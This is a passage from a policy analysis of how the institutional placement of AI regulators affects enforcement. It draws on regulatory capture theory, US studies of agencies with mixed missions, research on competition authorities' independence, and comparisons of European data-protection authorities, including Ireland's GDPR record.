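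A minimum number of hours does not guarantee good work. An official who would rather promote AI could fill the 40 hours with simple paperwork cases. The host may also control total staff time. If the law reserves 40 per cent of that time for enforcement and the host cuts the total from 100 hours to 60, enforcement gets 24 hours instead of 40. Deadlines can also backfire. Under Poland's law, a company's own reading of the AI Act prevails if the regulator answers late.

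### Control by politicians

A regulator can resist industry and still do whatever its minister wants. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, argues that the right structure depends on whom or what the agency should be independent from. Separating an agency from a ministry protects it mainly from politicians.

According to Wikisum, a collection of graduate students' reading notes, the political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1985 that American presidents seek control where they have the most flexibility, by moving policy decisions into the White House and using appointments to bring agencies into line. Moe did not regard this as a malfunction, because a neutral bureaucracy would leave the president weak.

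A minister who chooses an agency head with similar views rarely needs to give orders, because the two seldom disagree about which cases to open. Barkow argues that careful vetting therefore makes protection from dismissal less important than lawyers assume. An agency head who hopes for another government post also has a reason not to defy the people who award it. Barkow suggests requiring relevant expertise, which narrows the choice of candidates, and thinks this has helped make the American drug regulator more independent than other executive agencies. In a young field like AI, the requirement may have a drawback, since many qualified people have worked for the companies or for the ministry that funds them.

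Political control can strengthen enforcement as well as weaken it. A minister who won an election by promising to restrain AI companies could probably get results faster from a unit inside the ministry than from a commission appointed by the previous government. Placing the regulator close to the minister should therefore make enforcement less stable, but it will weaken enforcement only when the minister wants that.

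Politicians also influence an agency before it exists. Howell and Lewis (2002) argue that research on presidential control had overlooked presidents' influence over which agencies are created and how they are designed, which comes partly from the power to veto laws. Wikisum's notes on Moe's *The politics of bureaucratic structure* (1989) quote him as writing that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective", because its structure results from a contest among interest groups. Industry can therefore cause the selection problem too, since firms that could not stop an AI law might still get the regulator a small budget or a sympathetic host ministry.

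Such choices can last. Lewis (2004), in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that American agencies protected from the president outlived others. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warned that new AI institutions would be hard to change once established. This applies less to the institutes that ministers created by announcement than to regulators with their own statutes, where bad design does more harm because it is hard to undo.

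### The case for a shared home

People who want to keep regulation and promotion together usually argue that each job produces knowledge the other needs. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012) recounts the debate in the US Congress after the 2008 financial crisis over whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should keep supervising banks. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a predecessor, Paul Volcker, said its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Supporters added that supervision gave the Fed data it needed to set interest rates and to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that Lehman Brothers had hidden its debts while officials were on site, and that the Fed might be tempted to set monetary policy to protect struggling banks under its supervision. Congress left supervision with the Fed but moved consumer protection to a new bureau, formally within the Fed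 but with its own presidential appointee.

Both sides had a point, and Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) later modelled the trade-off formally. In the paper, staff with competing missions are less sure what matters most, and performance suffers. But one agency can do better than two if the tasks behind the missions need close coordination. For example, an AI ministry that funds a computing centre might learn how developers train models, and its inspectors could use that knowledge.

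The 100-hour illustration gives a rough idea of how large the benefit of coordination would have to be. A separate agency with 50 hours for enforcement would produce √50, or about 7.1 units, while the official in a host with w = 0.6 produces about 5.5. With the hours unchanged, shared knowledge would have to make enforcement about 27 per cent more effective to close the gap. At w = 0.75, it would have to make enforcement more than twice as effective. Coordination is thus a plausible defence of a mildly promotional host, but a poor defence of one that gives little weight to anything besides growth. Carrigan's own data show that US agencies combining regulation with other functions perform worse on average, though an average cannot show which agencies would gain from a split.

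One possible compromise is to keep regulators and promoters under the same parent organisation but give them different managers and offices. Carrigan found that this can reduce conflict but make it harder for staff to share what they know. Lee (2016) objects more broadly to the idea that each agency should have one core mission. Lee argues that an agency that puts a single goal first will tend to give its other goals only selective attention, and that assigning every problem to a separate agency places significant burdens on government and society.

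Closeness to power also has practical advantages. A ministry can lend a new body staff, computers and legal help. Where an AI safety institute tests models only with companies' agreement, a company may be more willing to cooperate if a senior minister asks. Stix thought that creating a purpose-built institution might be quicker and cheaper than changing an existing one. Poland's finance ministry, however, objected to a new body because of its cost.

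An isolated agency also risks being ignored. Biber distinguishes between agencies that may only comment on another agency's decisions and agencies that can block them. Comments work through persuasion or political pressure, so a ministry can launch its programme despite a safety agency's warning. The power to block is stronger but tends to bring lawsuits and delay. Biber's example is the US Fish and Wildlife Service. Other federal agencies must consult it about endangered species, and citizens can enforce its conclusions in court. For AI, the choice of ministry may matter less than whether anyone has to act on the safety body's findings.

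An independent regulator can also serve the industry it regulates. Stigler's example of a regulator that served its industry, the Interstate Commerce Commission, was the first modern independent commission in the United States, created in 1887 to avoid one-sided partisan control. He said economists constantly denounced it for favouring railways, and he thought it would change only if its political support and the way its commissioners were rewarded changed.

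In a later example from Barkow, the SEC, another independent commission, did not act against widespread abuses in mutual fund trading until New York's attorney general had brought a case. Some experts blamed the steady movement of staff between the SEC and private law firms. The attorney general is an elected politician, so here the official closer to politics enforced the law first.

A body that deals only with AI companies may be especially exposed to capture, because it hears from the same firms every day. Barkow notes that an agency with a broad remit may find it easier to resist any one group. That favours a general consumer or competition regulator over a new AI agency, provided the regulator has enough people who understand the technology. A new structure may come too late for an agency that firms have already captured. Bagley (2010) argues in *Agency Hygiene* that removing existing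 capture requires good information about how the capture works and the political will to act on it.

### What a security host changes

Capture theory barely applies to hosts such as France's defence secretariat or Italy's cybersecurity agency, whose main task is not to help an industry grow. Their staff with security clearances can compare a model's test results with intelligence about real attacks, and a developer may be more willing to show them how it protects its models from theft. A body that answers to the prime minister also has authority that a small agency lacks, and other ministries are more likely to reply to its requests.

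Secrecy makes the same body hard to judge. If it reports a dangerous flaw to a company in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the company fixed the flaw, or even whether the body checked for one. The press, courts and rival agencies then have less information with which to challenge a lenient decision.

A security host may also take a narrow view of harm. Its staff know how to look for attackers, and its government judges it by attacks and leaks. By Biber's reasoning, preventing unfair recruitment tools would become a secondary goal that is hard to measure, and would get little attention. Security services also buy AI and may want strong domestic suppliers, so they can have a reason to go easy on a company even without a mandate to promote the industry.

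### Predictions that evidence could contradict

- If a promotional mandate weakens enforcement, regulators with such hosts should act less often against large domestic firms than other regulators that apply the same law with similar powers and staff. Equal rates for similar breaches would count against the theory.
- If officials neglect what nobody measures, the shortfall should be largest in optional work, such as investigations without a complaint. An equally large shortfall in work with firm legal deadlines would suggest a different cause, such as a lack of staff.
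- Political control should make enforcement change more after an election in bodies close to a minister than in protected ones. It could go up or down. If both kinds of body remained equally steady under governments with opposed views of the industry, placement would matter less than this theory implies.
- The coordination argument implies that a regulator separated from its promotional host should lose something, at least for a few years: it should find fewer technical faults or get less information from companies. A split with no such loss would weaken the case for a shared home.
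- If Stigler was right about what drives regulators, moving one to a new host should have no lasting effect unless its political support or its officials' rewards also change. A lasting rise in enforcement after a move that left both of these, and the regulator's powers and budget, as they were would show that placement matters in its own right.

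## Statistical studies of mixed mandates and independence

If a second mission weakens regulators in general, agencies with one should perform worse on average, beyond a few famous failures. Carrigan tested this with ratings that the White House budget office gave to almost every US federal programme between 2002 and 2008. The office's examiners scored each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how far a programme met its goals. He traced 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the scores for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

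One regulatory programme alongside one of another kind, such as grants or research, was enough to make an agency a multiple-purpose regulator.

| Programmes the agency ran | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Non-regulatory only | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 |

The 106 agencies that did not mix the two averaged 56.9, nine points more than the multiple-purpose regulators. Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and for its political leaning, which academics, journalists and think-tank staff had rated in a survey. After these adjustments, the gap was 9.5 points, about 20 per cent of the average multiple-purpose score. It was the same size when he compared agencies only with others in the same department. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points.

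Scores also differ far more between individual agencies than between the averages for each type. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random multiple-purpose regulator would outscore a random agency of another type more than a third of the time. Mission mix, political leaning and funding together account for only 11 per cent of the variation in scores. A second mission is therefore a reason to expect somewhat worse work on average, but it only weakly predicts how a particular agency will perform.

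### Equally bad at both jobs

Carrigan found almost no difference within multiple-purpose regulators between the average scores of regulatory programmes (49.0) and other programmes (48.2). Agencies that spent a larger share of their budget on regulation did not score systematically better or worse. If these agencies sacrificed regulation to their other missions, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower than the rest. He concluded that the results contradict that idea.

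This evidence is not decisive, because agencies helped set their own goals. A captured regulator could set a low enforcement target, meet it and earn a good score.

Regulatory and non-regulatory programmes may also need to be judged by different standards. Regulatory programmes averaged 63.3 in agencies that only regulated and 49.0 in multiple-purpose regulators, a difference of 14.3 points. For non-regulatory programmes the difference was 8.0 points. The scores fit equal harm to both missions about as well as extra harm to regulation, because only eleven agencies purely regulated and chance could easily produce a 6.3-point gap between the two differences.

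Carrigan also tested whether staff in multiple-purpose regulators were confused about priorities. In government surveys from 2006 and 2008, an average of 29 per cent of their employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent in the other agencies. Agencies whose staff were clearer about this tended to score better. Multiple-purpose regulators still did substantially worse after he adjusted for the survey answers, so confusion explains only part of the gap.

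Unlike capture, confusion would damage the promotional work as well as the enforcement, so an industry ministry has a selfish reason to want the regulator somewhere else.

### Helping and restraining the same companies

Carrigan repeated the analysis for six other kinds of programme to check whether agencies that combine several kinds of work without regulating anyone had the same problem. Only agencies that combined services provided directly by federal employees with other work did significantly worse, by 11 points. Combining research and development with other programmes made almost no difference. Some of the other estimates are too imprecise to rule out a problem. Agencies that combined loans with other work scored 7.7 points lower, but the margin of error includes both no drop and a larger drop than the regulators had.

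His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), again found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. When one programme supports a person or company and another restrains them, employees become less certain of the agency's priorities, which helps to explain the poor performance.

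This is much closer to a promotional mandate than the broad category in the earlier analysis, which groups agencies that both study and regulate a hazard with agencies that subsidise the companies they inspect. South Korea's science ministry both promotes AI companies and can fine them, so it has the kind of conflict the article describes. The conflict should be milder in Canada, whose AI safety institute cannot restrain anyone. The article suggests that a government should look at what a ministry does to individual companies before it considers how many missions the ministry lists.

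### Problems with the performance scores

Agencies with conservative missions received higher ratings. A conservative shift about as large as the gap between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with a score 11 points higher, which exceeds the effect of mixing missions. The examiners worked for George W. Bush's White House, so the ratings may reflect political bias. Carrigan adjusted for political leaning, but the survey mostly measured it for whole departments, so it could not distinguish, for example, the mine safety regulator from the rest of the Labor Department. His comparison within departments helps with this, although agencies in the same department can also differ politically.

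A regulator could also score well without enforcing rules strictly. In its review of Carrigan's 2017 book, the Cato Institute noted that a heavy-handed regulator that efficiently destroyed an industry might do well on these ratings. A lenient regulator that met a target for issuing permits quickly might also do well. The scores do not include the number of breaches, investigations or penalties, so they cannot show whether multiple-purpose regulators punish fewer firms.

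The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Carrigan considered whether poor performance leads governments to reorganise agencies. He argued that this would hide some of the harm from combining missions, because splitting the worst multiple-purpose regulators would leave the better ones in the data. That is a fair reply to one version of the problem, but governments may also combine missions where the work is difficult and hard to divide. Such an agency might have scored badly under any structure.

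The ratings ended in 2008, so nobody can repeat the analysis on later scores from the same source. The 2018 article supports the main finding, but it is by the same researcher and also covers US federal agencies.

### Does legal independence make a regulator freer?

Researchers study independence to learn whether protecting a regulator from politicians improves its work. Legal protection helps only if it makes the agency freer in practice, that freedom changes its decisions, and the changed decisions are better. Most studies test only one of these steps.

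Hanretty and Koop's study of chief executives examined whether legal protection makes agencies more independent in practice. The sample included regulators of competition, finance, energy, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment in 17 countries. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection raised actual independence by about 0.2 points, on a scale where agencies typically differed from the average by 0.8 points.

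The study illustrates the scale with Greece's financial markets regulator. It would be as independent in practice as its German counterpart only if it had one of the strongest statutes in the sample and Greece became as law-abiding as Norway.

The raw correlation between law and practice is almost zero, at 0.03. The effect appears only after Hanretty and Koop adjust for differences between countries. This could happen if countries with a weaker rule of law had written stronger protections into their statutes. Because the raw correlation is so weak, their findings also conflict less than they appear to with the smaller comparison by Gilardi and Maggetti.

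The adjusted result is somewhat fragile, because the effect of legal protection was no longer statistically significant at the usual level when Hanretty and Koop counted new chief executives who arrived within nine or twelve months of a change of government, instead of six.

In one of their cases, a regulator may have lost his job for strict enforcement. Abel Mateus, the chairman of Portugal's competition authority, had argued with ministers over his aggressive action against former state-owned utilities, and the government did not reappoint him. Protection from dismissal is of limited use to a chair who depends on the same ministers for reappointment.

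### Independence and the work of competition authorities

Competition authorities, which act against cartels and monopolies, are useful for studying the later steps because many countries have one and their laws are similar. In the working paper *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?*, Guidi found that competition authorities in the EU with more legal independence investigated more cases and issued more decisions. This is the result that comes closest to measuring how vigorously authorities enforce the law.

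Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, later decided against such counts because authorities record investigations differently and a count treats large and small cases alike. He added that authorities keep some of their work confidential to protect companies that report their own cartels. These objections also apply to his earlier finding, so it calls for some caution.

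In the 2015 article, he studied whether the legal independence of competition authorities affects the economy. He scored independence in 27 EU countries between 1993 and 2009 using 34 indicators, and gave zero to countries that had no independent authority. He reasoned that if independence makes enforcement more credible, foreign investors should be less afraid that a government will favour national firms, and cartels should find it harder to keep prices high. He found no significant effect on either foreign investment or consumer prices.

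This is weak evidence about enforcement. Almost nothing in Guidi's models predicted foreign investment, not even the standard economic variables. He also acknowledged that breaches of competition law probably affect too small a part of the economy to show up in a general price index, so an authority could double its cartel cases without noticeably changing national inflation.

Koop and Hanretty (2018) used a more informative measure in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*. They took ratings of competition authorities, of up to five stars, from the trade publication Global Competition Review. Its staff combine data on caseloads and budgets with a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists. The staff look for authorities that take on politically sensitive cases, do not rely too much on informal settlements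 and win in court. The ratings therefore partly measure how vigorously authorities enforce the law, along with the quality of their legal and economic analysis.

Across 30 wealthy countries between 2005 and 2014, authorities with more legal independence earned higher ratings. An authority that was average on every measure had a 20 per cent chance of earning four stars or more. If its legal independence was in the top fifth instead, the chance was just over 40 per cent. Broader legal powers, such as the right to open investigations and impose fines, had a similar effect, and a hundred extra staff had a smaller one.

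Duties to report to politicians did not help. An authority in the top fifth for such duties had about a 12 per cent chance of four stars, though the negative effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. The duties were mostly routine, such as annual plans, budgets and reports, so the result may reflect the effect of paperwork more than a general drawback of accountability.

Koop and Hanretty's 315 yearly observations contain less information than 315 independent observations would, because an authority's stars hardly changed from one year to the next and its legal protection changed only when a government reformed it. In effect, they compared 46 versions of competition authorities. In the year for which the publication gave a figure, only about one in seven of the experts it identified answered its survey. Lawyers may also overrate an authority simply because it has a good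 reputation.

In individual cases, too, legal protection and ratings did not always match. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had some of the weakest legal protection in the sample, and German law places it in the economy ministry's portfolio, yet its rating rose from four stars to five. Turkey's authority had nearly the same protection as the US Federal Trade Commission but never came close to the FTC's rating.

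Reforms of two existing authorities also had mixed results, though two cases are too few to show much. Greece gave its competition authority much more protection in 2012, and the authority's rating rose from 2.5 stars before the reform to 3.5 by 2014. The Dutch authority gained protection in 2013, but its rating fell from 4 stars to 3.5.

In *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, Jordana and Rosas (2014) studied banking regulators in 81 countries and found that the value of a regulator's independence depends largely on the political context. A design that works in one country may therefore do little in another.

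### What happens to the host ministry in these studies

None of these studies compares regulators that do the same job under different ministries. The host is held constant, left out or reduced to a single characteristic:

| Study | Main comparison | Treatment of the host ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Carrigan | Agencies with and without mixed missions | One analysis ignores it; another compares only agencies within the same department |
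| Hanretty and Koop | Regulators with more and less legal protection | Records only how politically important the linked ministry is |
| Guidi (2015) | Countries with more and less independent competition authorities | Gives zero to every country without an independent authority, whichever ministry did the work |
| Koop and Hanretty | Independent competition authorities with more and less protection | Excludes authorities inside ministries |

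The exclusion in the last row matters most for AI, because many governments are choosing between an independent body and a unit inside a ministry. Koop and Hanretty left out the antitrust division of the US Justice Department, as well as the Belgian, Spanish and Dutch authorities for the years when they belonged to ministries. They had ratings for too few such bodies to make a proper comparison. Their results therefore concern how much protection to give an agency that is already separate from a ministry, not what an agency gains by leaving one.

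Hanretty and Koop found that regulators linked to politically important ministries were no less independent in practice than others, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to put an AI regulator in a powerful ministry. But a ministry's political importance is different from a mandate to promote an industry. A finance ministry and an interior ministry can be equally powerful and want very different things from a regulator.

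Their index also omits one part of placement, which is who appoints the agency's head. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, which developed the index using data on 175 agencies, dropped this question after finding that some items from earlier indices did not fit with the rest. That may be statistically sound, but it means a regulator whose head is chosen by the industry minister can score as high as one whose head is chosen by parliament.

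Carrigan's data hint that hosts differ. When he replaced political leaning with indicators for each agency's department, the analysis explained 28 per cent of the variation in agencies' scores, up from 9 per cent, even after a penalty for the extra variables. But departments also differ in the work they do and in how much the Bush administration liked that work, so this result does not isolate the effect of the host.

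The figures are still useful as rough starting estimates. American data give some support to the expectation that an AI regulator will do worse if it is housed with grant programmes, especially if the grants go to the companies it regulates. The expected loss in performance is moderate, with many exceptions, and a government cannot assume that enforcement will suffer more than promotion. In the competition results, strong legal powers improved an authority's chance of a high rating about as much as strong protection from politicians did. This suggests that a government that has already chosen an industry ministry can still help its regulator through strong legal powers, which a legislature can grant wherever the regulator sits.

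## Comparisons of data-protection authorities across Europe

Comparing the EU's data-protection authorities is close to a controlled comparison, because they all enforce the GDPR with the same powers and maximum fines. EU law requires each of them to act with "complete independence", so no government may run one as an ordinary ministry department. If formal independence largely determined how strictly a regulator enforces the law, these authorities should enforce the GDPR about equally strictly.

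### Three rulings on complete independence

A 1995 EU directive required data-protection authorities to act with "complete independence", and the GDPR kept the requirement. Governments disagreed about what the phrase meant until the European Commission sued three of them in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and won each time.

The first case, *Commission v Germany* (2010), concerned the data-protection authorities that supervised private companies in the German states. Every state put them under "state scrutiny", which let the state's government influence, cancel or replace their decisions. Germany argued that a regulator only needed independence from the companies it supervised, and that ministers accountable to parliament should be able to check decisions affecting citizens and firms. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a state government might want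 access to a company's data, or might favour companies that were important to the regional economy. An authority that knew its overseers' views might also adapt its decisions in advance, which the court called "prior compliance". The court said parliament could still hold the authorities accountable by defining their powers and requiring reports from them.

The court thus accepted much of the argument against promotional hosts, holding that the mere risk of political influence was enough to break the law. It did not have to find that any German authority had been lenient with a company, so the ruling does not show how much harm state scrutiny did, though it is good evidence of what EU law requires.

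Austrian law freed the members of the country's data-protection authority from instructions, but a federal official managed its daily business, its staff were employees of the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor could demand information about any part of its work. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice found all three arrangements incompatible with the authority's independence. The managing official's superiors assessed him for promotion, so he might comply with their wishes without being ordered to. The members had other jobs and relied heavily on the staff, who worked for a body the authority was supposed to supervise. The court allowed the authority's budget to be part of a ministry's budget, provided that the way it received staff and equipment left it independent.

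Poland's AI regulator, KRiBSI, looks a lot like the Austrian authority because a ministry employs its staff. A privacy authority built this way would probably be illegal. But the Austrian ruling interprets data-protection law, so it does not settle what independence the AI Act requires.

Hungary replaced its data-protection supervisor with a new authority in January 2012, before the supervisor had finished his six-year term. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the court held that a government may change the kind of authority it has, but must let the person in charge serve the full term unless the existing rules on removal apply. Otherwise, every head would work under the threat of early removal through restructuring. Hungary argued that a head who hopes for another term or another public post has a similar reason to please politicians. The objection is fair, and the ruling does not remove that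 incentive.

After these rulings, data-protection authorities still differ in who appoints the head and who approves the budget. But these differences are much smaller than those between, say, a ministry unit and an independent commission.

### What 18 authorities planned and did

Ido Sivan-Sevilla's *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* (2021) examines how authorities with similar legal protection approach enforcement. Seventeen national authorities and the one in Hamburg answered his survey, which asked about choices identified in interviews with current and former staff and other experts. He turned the answers into two scales from 0 to 4.

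The first scale measures the breadth of supervision. An authority scores a point for each of these practices:

- accepting complaints from anyone, including people the breach did not affect
- having to deal with every complaint
- opening investigations without a complaint
- widening an investigation beyond the original complaint

The second measures coercion. An authority scores points for fining without giving a second chance, fining without a prior warning, having had no lenient phase when the GDPR was new, and publishing the names of offenders. It gets half points for practices it follows only sometimes.

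Ten of the 18 authorities scored at least 2 on both scales, which Sivan-Sevilla calls a high-deterrence strategy. The authorities also understood the same law differently. Only six said they had to deal with every complaint.

The authorities' actions in 2019 and 2020 often did not match these strategies. Of the 15 with usable data, 11 chose a fine in less than half of their enforcement decisions, preferring tools such as warnings, reprimands and orders. Nine investigated about a third of complaints or fewer. The table shows seven of the authorities. Its last column is based on the number of fines, calculated by dividing each authority's total fines by its average fine.

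| Authority | Supervision (0–4) | Coercion (0–4) | Investigations per 100 complaints | Fines as a share of enforcement decisions | Fines per 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 3 | 3 | 61 | 47% | 287 |
| Bulgaria | 1 | 1.5 | 74 | 77% | 59 |
| Hamburg | 2 | 1 | 80 | 51% | 5 |
| Czech Republic | 3 | 0 | 3 | 83% | 4 |
| Romania | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9% | 3 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 50 | 16% | 0.6 |
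| Netherlands | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 24% | 0.1 |

Romania's authority described a strict approach but rarely fined anyone. The Czech authority described the mildest possible approach to sanctions, yet 83 per cent of its decisions were fines. It issued only about 19 fines after more than 4,300 complaints, and an authority that makes few formal decisions can have a high percentage of fines even if it rarely fines anyone. Slovakia's last figure is doubtful, because 352 complaints in two years is suspiciously low for a whole country.

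To explain the differences, Sivan-Sevilla used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that nearly always occur with an outcome. Most statistical methods instead estimate the average effect of each factor, which is hard with 18 cases. Each authority gets a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it meets each condition. For technical expertise, fewer than two experts counted as low, six as the midpoint and more than 12 as high. The other conditions were whether the authority said it had enough resources, whether its budget depended on fines, and how often newspapers wrote about data protection.

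Broad supervision was associated with two opposite combinations of expertise and resources. The authorities in France, Poland and Britain had many experts and said they had enough resources. Those in Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia had few experts and too little money, but said they supervised broadly. In most of the second group, actions fell well short of the declared strategy. No combination explained coercion, and press attention did not help explain any of the outcomes.

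Thin resources could plausibly explain the gap between plans and actions, but the method cannot establish that they caused it. The authorities judged their own resources, and an authority that disappoints the public has a reason to say it is underfunded or understaffed. Nearly half of the national authorities did not give complete answers, and Ireland is missing from the sample. The questionnaire also asked who appoints and dismisses each authority's head and who approves its budget. Sivan-Sevilla did not include those answers among the conditions he tested, so the study provides little evidence about placement apart from one aspect of funding.

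### Authorities whose budgets depend on fines

Bulgaria's data-protection authority said that its supervision was narrow, its approach to sanctions was fairly soft, and it lacked resources. Yet it opened 74 investigations for every 100 complaints, and more than three-quarters of its enforcement decisions were fines, which its budget depended on.

In Sivan-Sevilla's data, fines and budget are linked in Hamburg and Slovakia as well as in Bulgaria, which he discusses as a unique case. These three authorities averaged 72 investigations per 100 complaints, and fines made up an average of 58 per cent of their decisions. For the other 12, the averages were 28 investigations per 100 complaints and 28 per cent of decisions. noyb's count for 2018 to 2023 also fits this pattern, as Slovakia had the highest share of cases ending in a fine and Bulgaria had the second highest, at 4.19 per cent.

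Three authorities are too few to rule out coincidence, and their governments may have linked budgets to fines because they already wanted active enforcement. Still, this link is the only feature of institutional design in the study that is associated with clearly more investigations and fines, and theory predicts the association because officials do more of what increases their budget.

The drawback may be a preference for easy cases, which Velikonja saw at the SEC. Bulgaria's fines averaged about €24,000 in Sivan-Sevilla's data and less than €10,000 in 2025. Small fines may reflect small firms, but they are not evidence that funding an AI regulator this way would make it pursue large developers.

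### Many complaints, few investigators

For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) asked data-protection authorities what hindered their work. It conducted 70 interviews covering all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, it spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation and one who handled complaints or investigations.

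A large majority of data-protection authorities called inadequate money and staff a major obstacle. Their budgets had grown when the GDPR took effect, but so had their workload. Many authorities put complaints first, including trivial and repetitive ones, because the law requires an answer. Some had no time left to investigate risky uses of data on their own initiative. Biber's theory of neglected tasks predicts this, because people can go to court over unanswered complaints but outsiders don't notice investigations that never start.

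Besides funding problems, authorities had difficulty recruiting technical experts, because companies could pay more and some authorities had to recruit through general civil-service competitions. Several interviewees also described difficulties with companies that did not cooperate during investigations. In many countries, the law did not require companies to cooperate.

Interviewees mentioned political pressure less often than in FRA's earlier research. A few saw a risk where a ministry that ran large databases of personal data also had to approve the authority's budget. Such a ministry could use the budget to weaken its own supervisor without giving it instructions. But officials may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they gave in to a minister, while they risk nothing by complaining about money. The interviews are therefore better evidence about workload than about political influence.

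Critics outside the authorities doubt that money is the main problem. *5 years* (2023), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, found that the combined budgets of authorities in the European Economic Area had doubled, from €167 million in 2016 to about €330 million in 2022, though ten national authorities still had less than €2 million each. The privacy group noyb reported that budgets grew by as much as 130 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The Dutch authority had a budget of almost €37 million in 2023 and imposed €1.98 million in fines.

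noyb contrasts the 378 fines that Spain's authority issued in 2022, after 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of the country that year. The comparison is entertaining but unfair, since a speed camera supplies the proof with the ticket. noyb also brings many of the complaints itself, so it has a stake in how people judge the authorities. Its ranking of countries by the share of cases ending in a fine, 1.3 per cent on average, is still useful, because the same definition, applied to EDPB statistics, produces very different results from country to country.

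The most recent figures give a different ranking. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 2,161 fines from 30 countries, worth about €1.16 billion.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total value | Budget in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €23 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €24.3 million |
| Germany, all authorities | 499 | €48.1 million | €104.2 million |
| Croatia | 13 | €6.7 million | €1.4 million |
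| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €28.3 million |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €1.7 million |
| Sweden | 3 | €0.02 million | €12 million |

Ireland and France account for 88 per cent of the total value of fines, while Slovakia, Germany and Spain account for 63 per cent of the number. France looks extremely active in these figures but passive in noyb's ranking, where only 0.10 per cent of its cases ended in a fine. Dividing fines by budgets would be misleading, because the budgets are three years older than the fines and also cover advice and complaint handling. Still, a larger budget does not guarantee more or larger fines.

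Nobody has a complete list of GDPR fines since 2018. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts the total at €7.1 billion by January 2026, while CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) reports about €6.11 billion. CMS explains that national laws differ on whether authorities publish their fines, and that the number of cases is probably much higher than its database shows. An authority can look lenient in public databases because its country keeps penalties confidential.

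### Ireland: slow, strict or both?

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads cross-border cases against it. Other authorities can object once the lead authority circulates a draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles disputes they cannot resolve. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the pace of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) affects enforcement across the EU. A company without a European base has no lead authority, which is one reason authorities outside Ireland could act against some AI companies.

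The Irish Council for Civil Liberties counted only eight Irish decisions in cross-border investigations by January 2023, compared with 60 in Germany and 54 in France. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had settled most complaints amicably, which Irish law gives it broad discretion to do. In six of the eight decisions, the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish draft after other authorities demanded tougher action. The Board had overruled only one other country, and only once.

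These votes are the best evidence that the DPC was lenient, because the other authorities read the same drafts about the same companies and wanted larger fines. But they risk little by voting for a larger fine, whereas the DPC has to defend the decision against some of the world's best-funded legal departments. Eight decisions is also a small sample.

In three 2022 decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to investigate further. The DPC argued that the board does not supervise national authorities and cannot order one to open a broad new investigation. It asked the EU's General Court to annul the instructions, but the court dismissed the actions in January 2025. Independence can protect a strict authority from a lenient government, but the DPC's argument shows that a cautious authority can also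 invoke it against stricter colleagues.

Ireland's later record is harder to call lenient. It imposed the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, according to TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025*. noyb objects that its two biggest cases against Meta, worth almost €1.6 billion together, had to go through the EDPB before the DPC imposed the fines, and that little of the DPC's total remains without them. But by noyb's own figures, about €1.3 billion would remain for 2018 to 2023. Some of those remaining fines also followed disputes at the EDPB, which issued binding decisions on WhatsApp, Instagram and TikTok.

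Comparing noyb's total with the DPC's own suggests that Ireland imposed roughly another €1.2 billion in fines between the start of 2024 and April 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the board adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, so the DPC fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 without a board vote forcing it to. The DPC may have come to believe in stricter enforcement, or it may have learned what the other authorities would demand and written its drafts accordingly. The second would be a form of prior compliance, this time in favour of enforcement.

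An authority that imposes large fines can still be slow, and the size of its fines partly depends on which companies have their headquarters in the country. Luxembourg ranks second in noyb's table of average yearly fines, with €124 million. Almost all of that comes from one €746 million fine on Amazon, which a Luxembourg court upheld in March 2025. In 2025, Luxembourg's authority imposed seven fines totalling €216,000.

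Ireland's interest in keeping technology companies may have weakened the DPC. The Court of Justice worried about this kind of local economic interest in the German case, and ICCL criticises the Irish government for resisting an independent review of the authority. But the government raised the DPC's budget from about €5 million in 2016 to €23 million in 2022, which would be unlikely if it wanted to underfund the authority. Heavy caseloads, fear of losing in court and a legal preference for settlement could also explain the DPC's early record. Comparing countries cannot separate these explanations, because no other authority leads cases against as many of the largest technology companies.

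### When independence hardly varies

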